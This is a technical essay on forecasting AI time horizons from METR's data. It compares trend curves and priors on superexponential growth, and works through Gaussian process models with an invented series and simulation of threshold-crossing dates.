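In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared a linear trend in model ability with a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. Moss estimated the trend together with each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of passes and failures, whereas METR fits a trend to horizons it has already estimated. The four shapes' scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, and their probability forecasts for individual attempts were almost equally accurate.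 The table gives the mean crossing dates at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve | One month (167 hours) | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

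The crossing dates from the three rising curves span ten months for the one-month threshold and 31 months for the 125-year threshold. Going from one month to 125 years, or 1,500 work-months, requires about 10.6 doublings. The linear curve takes 46 months to cover this distance, in line with its doubling time of 4.3 months. The quadratic curve takes 25 months, an average of 2.4 months per doubling.

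Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date stayed where the prior had put it, so the data contained no information about it. The data were informative about the power law's exponent, which came out above one. This counts against subexponential growth, at least within that family of curves.

These results came from METR's newer data. Kwa suggested in reply that the full series since 2019 would favour a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upward. When Moss combined the old and new data, the four scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. The combined series has a kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. A line with a break would be the natural candidate, but Moss did not fit one because the models take a long time to run.

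The calendar dates in the table already look late. Following the linear trend back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling gives a horizon of about 5 hours in mid-November 2026, but METR had measured about 16 hours for Claude Mythos by May. The intervals are also too narrow, because Moss, like METR, treats human task times as exact. The gaps between the curves are therefore more useful than the dates.

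### Epoch's test of eight curves

A curve with more parameters always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so a better test is how well it predicts data it has not seen. In April 2026, Epoch AI ran such a test on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It compared eight curves:

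- a single straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all others;
- a line with at most one break, at a date chosen by the fitting procedure;
- a line with a logarithmic bend, a + t(b + c ln t);
- a quadratic;
- a power law with p > 1;
- an exponential, a + be^(ct), which for METR's data means exponential growth of the logarithm itself;
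- a hyperbola.

Epoch first fitted each curve to data up to January 2024 for METR's horizons and up to June 2024 for the ECI. It measured the curve's errors on all later data, added the next observation to the fitted data, and repeated the process. This method, called expanding-window validation, reproduces the situation of a forecaster who refits the curve after every release. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after the fitted data ended. To test the ranking, it dropped individual observations or blocks of them and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

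The two separate lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line did best on WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be why recent training methods helped less there. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

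This is good evidence that progress on the other three measures sped up, but much weaker evidence about whether it will keep speeding up. Two lines imply that the doubling time will stay constant at the newer rate, while a quadratic implies that it will keep getting shorter. On individual measures, several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a growth rate.

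A six-month test can hardly distinguish the trend curves. In the example of a doubling time that falls from six months to four, the line and the curve are only half a doubling apart six months after the data end. The two lines also benefited from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to separate reasoning models from others. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison could not have detected a plateau like that of a logistic curve.

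### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The researchers used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, which their fit puts at June 6, 2025. METR had reported that its own logistic fit put the inflection far in the future.

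The paper does not state the ceiling, but we can estimate it. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, at about 110 minutes. The ceiling should therefore be close to four hours.

Later models went far past four hours. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval wide enough to include four hours. It then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval entirely above four hours, and about 16 hours for Claude Mythos. METR changed its task suite in the meantime, but that change is much too small to explain a fourfold difference, so the simple S-curve has failed as a forecast.

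One reason is probably that the researchers fitted it by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimizes errors in the horizon's logarithm. In raw time, a 10% error for a model with a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, while a tenfold error for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds, is less than half a minute. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on a few models from 2025, over a period too short to show exponential growth clearly.

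Their second model has two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning ability:

h = γ₁ b(d) (1 + γ₂ r(d))

Both b and r are logistic functions of the release date, and r applies only to reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. This model stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from o3, that trend is still below 8 hours in July 2026, about half of what METR had already measured for Mythos. The second model's forecasts were therefore also too low, even before its plateau.

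The idea behind the model is more durable than its fit. The researchers prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and eventually plateaus. Each S-curve represents a technology. On the log scale, a technology adds to the slope until it passes its inflection point, and then its contribution fades, so new technologies have to arrive to keep the slope up. But the proof assumes that all the technologies are present from the start, which means the growth rate can only fall. That version cannot explain the acceleration in 2024. The fitted model can, because it adds reasoning partway through.

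Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they did not present either model as a rigorous forecast. They acknowledge that all their comparisons use the same data for fitting and testing. They also ask whether there will be another advance on the scale of reasoning, which remains an open question that curve fitting can't answer.

METR had considered more complex curves and rejected them. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a straight line on the log scale explained at least 96% of the variation with two parameters. With data from only 12 frontier models, METR expected extra parameters to fit noise. It also noted that the exponential curve is nearly a special case of faster-growing ones, so a good exponential fit doesn't rule them out.

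These are good reasons to use two parameters to describe the past, but weaker reasons to use only two in a forecast, because leaving out a parameter amounts to being certain of its value. A straight line, for example, sets the bend to exactly zero. METR acknowledges the problem when it says that most of its uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and differences between its tasks and real work, which its error bars leave out.

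### How much weight superexponential growth deserves

Since the data can't determine the curve's shape, forecasters have argued about how much prior weight to give each option. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland gave superexponential growth 45%, exponential growth 45% and subexponential growth 10%. Jurkovic preferred 40%, 50% and 10%, in the same order. The AI Futures Project later said in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that 45% had been too low for superexponential growth.

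It gives two main arguments. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and no exponential reaches infinity in finite time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also contains a version of this argument. Second, later doublings should be easier. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require new knowledge, but going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more of the same planning and error correction, and an AI that has those skills can apply them repeatedly.

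The project makes this claim about effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it. The claim isn't directly about calendar time. If effective compute grew more slowly, doublings could get easier without arriving any faster.

*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* argued in 2025 that a superexponential fit to METR's measurements deserves less than 5% weight. Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, expects growth to become superexponential eventually, once AI speeds up AI research, but objects to inferring the future rate of acceleration from present data. Reasoning models used a new training method that started with little compute, so developers could increase that compute very quickly for a while. Once it approached the amount used for older methods, it could grow no faster than theirs, and progress should slow towards the long-run trend.

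Hilton also gives a theoretical reason for a straight line. When tasks are twice as long, an AI in training gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice the compute to learn them. If compute grows exponentially, so does the horizon. Even if an AI gains skills that make later doublings easier, Hilton sees a real extra difficulty in longer projects, because a project of ten million person-years still requires someone to combine ten very intricate projects of a million person-years each.

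In reply, Lifland mostly agrees that past measurements barely distinguish the two hypotheses, and bases the weight on the conceptual arguments. Lifland finds it very unintuitive that going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks should take as much effective compute as going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks. Hilton and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about tasks far longer than any that METR has measured.

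The argument from infinite horizons depends on how one defines the horizon. METR defines it by a fixed success rate, so even an extremely capable AI may have a finite horizon, because small chances of error accumulate over a long enough task. A commenter under Hilton's post objects that a system with 99% reliability on million-year tasks must do worse on ten-million-year tasks, since the longer task could consist of ten of the shorter ones in a row. The AI Futures Project instead compares AI with people in its version of the argument, and people make errors on long tasks too.

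*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures a horizon of this second kind, the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers. It doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. We can see why from the logistic curves. If people and the AI have 50% horizons h_H and h_A and slopes β_H and β_A, the two curves cross at the task length t* given by

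log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H)/(β_A − β_H)

The denominator goes to zero as the AI's slope approaches the human one, so t* can become infinite while h_A stays finite. For example, suppose the human horizon is 1.5 hours with a slope of 0.5, and the AI's 50% horizon stays at 4 hours. If the AI's slope falls from 0.8 to 0.6, t* rises from about 20 hours to about 540.

A human-relative horizon is therefore likely to grow superexponentially as AI approaches human reliability. But it relies on METR's human success rates, which METR considers too low. The human testers had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, partly because the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early and move on. A forecaster who finds the infinite-horizon argument convincing should check that the threshold and the argument define the horizon the same way, because evidence for one definition is weak evidence for the other.

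An exponential fits the horizons, as METR defines them, better than a curve with a singularity in the near future. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* reported the opposite, but *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than* found an error in the analysis. Correcting it reversed the result, and the first post's author accepted the correction.

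Hilton has since had some doubts because of AI's progress in mathematics. Hilton quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who noticed that the best models moved each year to problems that take people about ten times longer: five seconds for grade-school problems, then about one minute, ten minutes, and 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown extended the pattern and guessed that AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2028, but AI solved one in 2026. The guess fits the pattern if such a problem takes a mathematician 1,000 hours, because a tenfold increase per year from 100 minutes reaches 1,000 hours in 2.8 years.

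Hilton says a careful study confirming this apparent break would be substantial evidence against the argument for exponential growth. Such a study would have to account for selection bias, because people hear about the problems AI solved but not about similar ones it failed to solve. A reply to Hilton notes that Epoch's index for mathematics shows no obvious superexponential growth, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. One solved problem is also weak evidence about a 50% horizon, which requires success on half of all comparable problems.

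A weight below 5% on any lasting acceleration now looks too low, though Hilton's objection to extrapolating a bend from a few points is still sound. Hilton's own rule is to fit a straight line to a period as long as the forecast horizon, so a one-year forecast uses the last year of data and a five-year forecast uses the last five. But a single year of data may include only a few models, and the forecast can change abruptly as the horizon grows. Giving the slope a wide prior achieves something similar with fewer jumps.

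### Priors on parameters and averages over curves

A Bayesian forecaster gives each parameter of a curve a prior distribution, then uses the data to reweight the parameter's possible values. For a straight line, it is easiest to put the prior on the doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the doubling time a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed) with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. For a horizon of 32 hours in mid-November 2026, that range puts the 167-hour threshold 6 to 21 months away and the 125-year threshold 32 to 116 months away.

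A ceiling needs a prior even more, since early data hardly constrain it. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record scores and gave its upper limit a normal prior with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. Moving the limit by 0.25 changed the date of crossing their threshold, a score of 1.5, by about half a year. The prior also implies a 2% chance that the ceiling lies below 1.5 and the crossing never happens, which many forecasters would consider too small. Because a prior that looks vague about a curve's parameters can still strongly favor certain crossing dates, it is useful to draw random curves from the prior before adding any data and look at the dates they imply.

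The prior for the bend can depend on the horizon. In May 2025, Lifland replaced the fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that starts lower and rises as horizons get longer. This change fits the argument about skills, which is stronger for longer tasks, and it made that model's median date five months later.

To combine several curves, the forecaster gives curve k a weight w_k, with weights that add up to one, and averages the probabilities:

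P(T ≤ t) = Σ w_k P(T ≤ t | curve k)

In a full Bayesian calculation, w_k is proportional to the curve's prior weight times the probability of the observed data under that curve, averaged over its parameters. For METR's data, the weights should stay close to the prior ones. Treating a six-point difference in Moss's prediction score as a difference in log-likelihood would favour one curve by 400 to 1, and the score is far too noisy to support that much confidence.

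For example, we could weight Moss's dates for the 125-year threshold by giving the linear curve 40% and the other three curves 20% each. The probabilities for each curve in the table are rough readings of Moss's intervals, and the weights are only illustrative.

| Curve | Weight | Crossed by end of 2030 | Crossed by end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 1% | 99% |
| Quadratic | 20% | 85% | nearly 100% |
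| Power law | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| Saturating | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 31% | 79% |

The median of the mixture falls in the spring of 2032. The mixture has no mean date, because a fifth of the probability belongs to a curve that never crosses the threshold. Among the curves that do cross, the mean is May 2031, which is one of the less likely times within the main range because it falls between the distribution's two humps. The two accelerating curves produce the hump around 2030, and the straight line produces the one in mid-2032.

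Averaging the curves themselves would be a mistake. The average of a rising line and a flat one is a line with half the slope, which eventually crosses every threshold. A forecaster who began with a 50% chance of a plateau would end up forecasting a crossing that is late but certain.

The weights given to the curves can affect the forecast more than anything within the individual curves. Suppose a forecaster considers only Moss's linear and quadratic fits. The probability of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is about 5% if the quadratic gets a weight of 5%, Hilton's upper limit, and about 39% if it gets 45%, Lifland's original weight.

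## Adding the Gaussian process around the trend

Some scores lie above the chosen trend curve and some below. The GP uses those gaps to forecast the months after the last score. The forecast depends on the kernel and also on how the forecaster estimates the trend, because the same few scores have to determine both.

### A small invented series

The following invented series is small enough to work through by hand. It has five scores, six months apart, on the base-2 logarithmic scale, so 0 means one hour and 3.7 means about 13 hours.

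| Year | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (log₂ hours) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Least-squares line | 0.10 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Residual | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

The least-squares line is 0.1 + 1.9t, with t in years, or a doubling every 6.3 months. For now, we assume this line is exactly right. The deviation around it has a squared exponential kernel with standard deviation s = 0.3, close to the scatter of the residuals, and length scale ℓ = 0.5 years.

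If we condition on the last residual alone and ignore noise, the expected deviation after year 2 is

−0.2 exp(−(t − 2)² / (2 × 0.5²))

The low last score pulls the central forecast below the line by 0.12 doublings at year 2.5, 0.03 at year 3 and 0.0003 at year 3.8, which is about when the line reaches the 167-hour threshold. The line climbs that last amount in under two hours, so the low score has practically no effect on the central forecast that far ahead. The GP still adds uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.24 doublings at year 2.5 and 0.30 from year 3 onwards.

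### Estimating the trend and the deviation together

That band is too narrow, because the slope comes from five scattered scores and any error in it affects the forecast more with each year of extrapolation. The solution is to treat the trend's coefficients as unknown and estimate them together with the deviation.

For a straight line, let β contain the intercept and the slope, let **h**(t) = (1, t), and let H be the matrix whose rows are **h** at the observation dates. Let V = K + N be the combined covariance of the deviation and the noise. If β were known, the central forecast would be **h**(t)ᵀβ + **c**(t)ᵀV⁻¹(**y** − Hβ), as before. Collecting the terms that contain β gives

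**c**(t)ᵀV⁻¹**y** + **r**(t)ᵀβ, with **r**(t) = **h**(t) − HᵀV⁻¹**c**(t)

The scores are normal around Hβ with covariance V. Without prior information about β, its posterior is therefore normal with covariance (HᵀV⁻¹H)⁻¹ and mean

β̂ = (HᵀV⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀV⁻¹**y**

This is the generalized least-squares estimate. It equals the ordinary one when the errors are independent and equally large. To get the forecast, we average over β. The total variance is the variance that would remain if β were known, plus the variance of the central forecast as β varies:

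mean: **h**(t)ᵀβ̂ + **c**(t)ᵀV⁻¹(**y** − Hβ̂)

variance: k(t, t) − **c**(t)ᵀV⁻¹**c**(t) + **r**(t)ᵀ(HᵀV⁻¹H)⁻¹**r**(t)

The mean is the estimated trend plus the GP's correction for how far the scores lie from it. The last term of the variance comes from uncertainty in the trend's coefficients. Far beyond the data, **c**(t) goes to zero and **r**(t) becomes (1, t), so this term grows with the square of the distance from the data. So if the slope is uncertain, the forecast's uncertainty keeps growing even when the deviation from the trend is stationary.

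In the invented series, still without noise, the standard deviation at year 3.8 rises from 0.30 to 0.69 doublings, which widens the 95% interval for the time horizon from a factor of 1.5 in each direction to a factor of 2.5. The result is similar, at 0.64 doublings, if half of the scatter is noise. A forecaster who fits the line by ordinary least squares and then treats it as known gets nominal 95% intervals that contain the true level at year 3.8 only about 58% of the time, even if the true path is a straight line plus a deviation with this kernel.

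A forecaster who has prior information about the coefficients can give them a normal prior with mean **b** and covariance B. This changes HᵀV⁻¹H to HᵀV⁻¹H + B⁻¹ in both formulas and moves the estimate towards **b**. It is equivalent to using a GP with prior mean **h**(t)ᵀ**b** and kernel k(t, t′) + **h**(t)ᵀB**h**(t′). The linear kernel that Corani and colleagues add to their model has the form of the second term in this kernel.

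These formulas are exact when the trend is a line, a quadratic or another weighted sum of fixed functions. They do not apply directly to a logistic curve, a hyperbola or a power law with an unknown exponent. For those, the forecaster can draw many sets of trend parameters from the posterior, apply the known-trend formulas to each set and pool the results.

### Why the trend and the deviation compete

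Each score is the sum of trend, deviation and noise, and a short series contains little information about how large each part is. The invented scores could come from a trend with a slope of 1.9 and small deviations, or from one with a slope of 1.6 and a deviation that climbs from about −0.3 to 0.3 over the two years. Both explanations give the same curve through the data, but their forecasts separate after year 2 because the deviation fades while the trend continues at the same slope. By year 3.8, the two trend lines are 0.84 doublings apart.

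The choice of kernel alone can change the slope. With the kernel from the example and no noise, generalized least squares gives −0.02 + 1.83t instead of 0.1 + 1.9t. Under this kernel, scores six months apart are closely related, so the second and fourth scores, which are the high ones, add little to what their neighbours already show. At year 3.8 the new line is 0.4 doublings below the old one.

Statisticians have studied this problem in computer simulations of physical systems. In *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) considered how to estimate a simulation's unknown parameters from real measurements when the simulation is only approximately correct. They modelled the gap between simulation and reality, known as model discrepancy, as a GP with mean zero. In a capability forecast, the parametric trend corresponds to the simulation and the deviation from it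 to the discrepancy.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied what this does to estimates and forecasts in a deliberately simple case. A machine turns effort x into work, and friction reduces its output from 0.65x to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The analyst does not know about the friction and fits a straight line through the origin.

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, estimated a slope of 0.562 (standard error 0.029) from 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4. With 91 measurements, the estimate was 0.571 (standard error 0.012), more than six standard errors below the true value of 0.65. The extra data only made the analyst more certain of a wrong answer. The estimate also depended on the range of efforts measured, and was 0.528 for efforts between 2 and 6.

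Adding a GP for the discrepancy made the uncertainty about the slope much wider, and it no longer shrank misleadingly as data accumulated, but the slope estimate still missed the true value. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the measured range, were accurate and improved with more data. The measurements stopped at an effort of 4, and more data did not help predictions at 6, which got worse further out. O'Hagan explains that for any slope, some discrepancy makes the sum of trend and discrepancy match reality exactly. Even unlimited measurements would determine only that sum within the measured range, and extrapolation depends on knowing the trend and the discrepancy separately.

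Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true slope only after they gave the GP realistic information about friction. They required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the discrepancy to be falling at two higher levels of effort. To extrapolate, the analyst also needs to know how the discrepancy behaves outside the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". The lecture slides *Uncertainty quantification* use the same machine as an example and present adding a GP as appealing but flawed.

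A capability trend doesn't have a true slope the way a machine has a true efficiency, so missing the parameter matters less here, but failing to extrapolate matters just as much. The dispute between Hilton and Lifland about superexponential growth is partly about what belongs to the trend and what is a deviation from it. Hilton expects the fast progress that came with reasoning models to slow towards the long-run trend, which makes it a deviation. A forecaster who extends the faster pace treats it as part of the trend.

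The two views imply different kernels. Two years of growth at a four-month doubling time adds 2.6 more doublings than two years at seven months. To treat all of that difference as a deviation from the trend, a forecaster needs a large s and a length scale ℓ of at least a year or two. With s = 0.3 and ℓ = 0.5, the model would attribute nearly all of it to the trend. The scores can't determine which kernel is right, so the forecaster has to argue for one on other grounds, such as whether the cause of the acceleration can continue.

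### What each kernel does beyond the data

The kernel's assumptions matter most after the last observation, where no data can make up for a poor choice.

A common alternative to the squared exponential is the Matérn 3/2 kernel, which produces rougher curves. For two dates a time d apart, its covariance is

s²(1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

Both kernels are stationary, so the deviation from the trend returns to zero and its standard deviation never exceeds s. Fendick's *Gaussian Processes for Local Polynomial Forecasting of Time Series* equates forecasting with extrapolating the trend when the history is short and the forecast date is distant.

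Other deviations don't return to the trend. Brownian motion is a random walk in continuous time. Its expected future value is its last observed value, and its variance grows in proportion to the time since that observation. In integrated Brownian motion, the deviation's rate of change follows a random walk, so the deviation is expected to keep changing at its latest rate. Its variance grows with the cube of the elapsed time. *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference* (Sebastian and Minin, 2025) gives the formulas for both.

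The table shows four kernels applied to the invented series, again assuming that the trend is known and using only the last residual. The step sizes of the two Brownian versions give a standard deviation of 0.30 at half a year ahead, and the integrated version starts with a rate of change of zero.

| Kernel | Expected deviation, year 3.8 | SD, year 2.5 | SD, year 3.8 | SD, year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
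| Squared exponential | −0.0003 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Matérn 3/2 | −0.003 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Brownian | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Brownian | −0.20 | 0.30 | 2.05 | 9.49 |

The four kernels give nearly the same standard deviation half a year ahead, but by year 7 the largest is more than 30 times the smallest. The forecast for a distant threshold depends heavily on whether the deviation returns to the trend at all, and very little on the choice between squared exponential and Matérn.

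Brownian motion suits events that permanently raise or lower the level, such as a training method that adds one doubling and has no further effect. Integrated Brownian motion suits a pace of progress that drifts, which plausibly describes AI, since its doubling time has changed. But it makes long forecasts almost uninformative. At year 7, the 95% interval extends about 19 doublings in each direction, a factor of roughly 400,000.

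A Brownian deviation also changes the estimate of the trend. Because its steps are independent, the best estimate of the slope from noiseless scores is the last score minus the first, divided by the time between them. This gives 1.85 for the invented series. Fifty more noiseless scores between those two dates would not change this estimate or make it more certain. Including uncertainty about the slope raises the standard deviation at year 3.8 from 0.57 to 0.78.

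Sebastian and Minin compared such kernels on a different problem, estimating how many people each infected person goes on to infect. In 100 simulated outbreaks, the 95% intervals from a simple random walk contained the true value 99.4% of the time and were 0.45 wide on average. Those from integrated Brownian motion contained it 93.8% of the time and were half as wide, and those from an approximate Matérn GP contained it 92.9% of the time and were 0.27 wide. All the curves were estimated after the outbreaks were over.

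When the researchers estimated only the latest value each week in one of the outbreaks, the average width for integrated Brownian motion was 0.50, compared with 0.22 in the full comparison. A forecast starts from this end of the series, where estimates are less certain. But the study did not test predictions of future values, so it can't show which kernel suits forecasting a crossing date several years away.

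For AI capability, a stationary deviation around a line with an uncertain slope is probably a better starting point than either Brownian version. At long horizons, the standard deviation of its forecast grows in proportion to the horizon, which is faster than with a Brownian deviation and slower than with an integrated Brownian one. The model accounts for uncertainty about the current pace of progress but not for a future change in pace, which requires a model with breaks.

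### Kernel parameters from a short series

The forecaster also needs values for s, ℓ and the noise variance. Standard software picks the values that make the observed scores most probable, a method called maximizing the marginal likelihood. When there are few scores, many different values make them almost equally probable.

The residuals in the invented series alternate in sign, which looks like independent noise. If noise accounts for all the variance, there is no deviation and the forecast is an ordinary regression. If half the variance is noise and half is a deviation with a length scale of six months, the five residuals are about half as probable as under noise alone, with the line held fixed. Maximizing the likelihood would drop the deviation completely, even though this evidence against it is weak. A six-month deviation with no noise would make neighbouring residuals alike, so the data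 are strong evidence against it. The calculations without noise above therefore only illustrate the method.

The solution is to put priors on the kernel parameters too. The table shows how much this improved median results in M1 and M3, the two forecasting competitions Corani and colleagues used to test their GP. The last column shows how much the average log probability density of the actual outcomes fell without priors.

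| Series | Median length | Increase in absolute error without priors | Fall in log density without priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 quarterly | 40 | 32% | 1.59 |
| M3 quarterly | 44 | 29% | 0.76 |
| M1 monthly | 66 | 24% | 0.54 |
| M3 monthly | 115 | 23% | 0.22 |

A fall of 1.59 means that the forecasts gave the actual outcomes about one fifth of the probability density that forecasts with priors gave them. The forecasts worsened most for the shortest series and least for the longest, but length may not be the only cause, because quarterly and monthly series also differ in other ways. Even the shortest group had a median of 40 observations, while studies of METR's record-setting models have fitted trends to between 12 and 15 observations.

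A forecaster should not copy the values of these priors, which come from monthly M3 series. The prior on the squared exponential length scale has a median of 3 years and a 95th percentile of 15.4 years, and about two thirds of it lies above two years. In AI data since 2024, a deviation lasting more than two years would be almost impossible to tell apart from the trend.

A prior on the length scale for AI could be based on how long the causes of deviations usually last. If a burst of progress typically comes from one generation of models or one new training method, a median of around a year is reasonable, with some probability for values several times longer or shorter. Corani and colleagues used the single most probable set of parameters for each series, but with a dozen scores it's safer to draw many sets from the posterior and average their forecasts, because not knowing the length scale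 is a major source of uncertainty.

### Learning the prior from past curves

If many similar curves are available, the forecaster can learn the whole prior from them instead of choosing a trend and a kernel. In *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, Lin and colleagues use the average of past curves as the prior mean and their covariance as the kernel. For S fully observed curves f₁, …, f_S:

m(t) = (1/S) Σ fᵢ(t)

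k(t, t′) = (1/S) Σ (fᵢ(t) − m(t))(fᵢ(t′) − m(t′))

If past curves rose quickly and then flattened, the prior mean has the same shape. If curves that were ahead early usually stayed ahead, the kernel gives early and late dates a high covariance, so an early lead changes the whole forecast instead of fading after one length scale. When curves have missing stretches, Lin and colleagues alternate between filling in the gaps and updating the mean and covariance.

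They tested the method by predicting the rest of a neural network's training curve from its beginning, using data from 35 tasks with 2,000 networks each. The learned GP had smaller errors and better uncertainty estimates than a power law or a neural network built for this purpose. Its advantage was greatest when only a small part of the curve was visible, the case most like forecasting from early capability data.

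Its results on ordinary time series were more mixed. Across 97 datasets, it had an average rank of 7.6 among 16 methods, compared with 12.4 for a GP with a squared exponential kernel and 8.6 for ARIMA, a standard statistical method. But on the economic and financial datasets, its average rank was 8.7, compared with 3.5 for ARIMA.

Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, applied the method at Meta, where engineers want to know whether a change to a recommendation model will help before they do a full training run. They trained a smaller version and used a GP learned from earlier training curves to predict where its curve would end. Compared with using the small version's result directly, this reduced the average error by 15% on one model and by 10% to 67% on three outputs of a much larger one. The tests covered only 14 and 7 proposed changes, and the reported standard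 errors are nearly as large as the average errors, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Plain stationary kernels can also work well if they share information between curves. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Gaussian Processes for Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Structure*, multiplied a kernel over training time by a kernel over the networks' settings, so that networks with similar settings have similar predicted curves. With 10 parameters, the model predicted final accuracy about as precisely as a neural network with 14.69 million, though its probabilities were slightly worse. The model could use curves from networks that had already trained for longer to predict how the others would continue. A forecast of the AI frontier has no such curves to use, because no other system has gone further along the same scale.

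Without related curves or a built-in trend, GPs extrapolate poorly. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) predicted how models improve with more data, computation or size. One of their baselines was a GP with a kernel learned by a neural network. Its error on image tasks, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.197, compared with 0.042 for a fitted variant of the power law.

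Their own method reached 0.028. It is a neural network trained on 1.6 million artificial curves, drawn from a prior made of power-law-like pieces with random breaks between them. A prior used this way doesn't have to be a GP, because the forecaster only needs to simulate curves from it. But the researchers adjusted the prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones, which may have helped the method in the tests. They also left out breaks that occur on a falling curve after the observations end, because they considered these too hard to predict. Such a break could affect a crossing date more than anything in the observed data.

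The main obstacle to using these methods for AI capability is the lack of past curves. The GP of Lin and colleagues improved steadily as they added more curves, and they say that stronger parametric assumptions may be necessary when there are few. Having few curves limits the GP because every curve drawn from its learned prior is the average past curve plus a weighted sum of the past curves' differences from that average. With three past curves, the prior can vary in only two independent ways, and it gives zero probability to any curve that departs from the average in another way.

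METR's horizons, the ECI and the mathematics index would provide three curves, but they are not independent, since reasoning models raised all of them at about the same time. They also stop at the present, so they don't show what follows. The curves for older benchmarks that have gone from near-zero scores to saturation are complete, but they flatten because the tests run out of hard questions. A prior learned from those raw scores would predict the same plateau for AI itself.

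## From a forecast curve to a distribution of dates

A GP forecast gives a range of levels for each future date, but the forecaster needs a range of dates for one fixed level. Simulation is the most general way to get it. The forecaster draws many possible futures from the model and notes when each reaches the threshold.

### Simulating whole paths

One round of the simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a trend curve, its coefficients and the kernel parameters from their posterior distribution.
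2. With those values fixed, draw one whole future path on a grid of dates, such as every week until 2040.
3. Record the first date on which the path is at or above the threshold.
4. If the path stays below the threshold to the end of the grid, record "not crossed".

Ten thousand rounds are usually enough. A probability of 10% then has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

Step 2 draws the levels at all dates together. For fixed parameters, the GP's formulas give a list **μ** of the mean levels at the grid dates and a matrix Σ of the covariances between the levels at every pair of dates. The software factors Σ into LLᵀ, draws a list **z** of independent standard normal numbers, and computes the path as **μ** + L**z**. Each path keeps the same slope from start to finish. If the slope changed at random every week, fast and slow weeks would cancel out and the uncertainty about the slope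 would nearly vanish.

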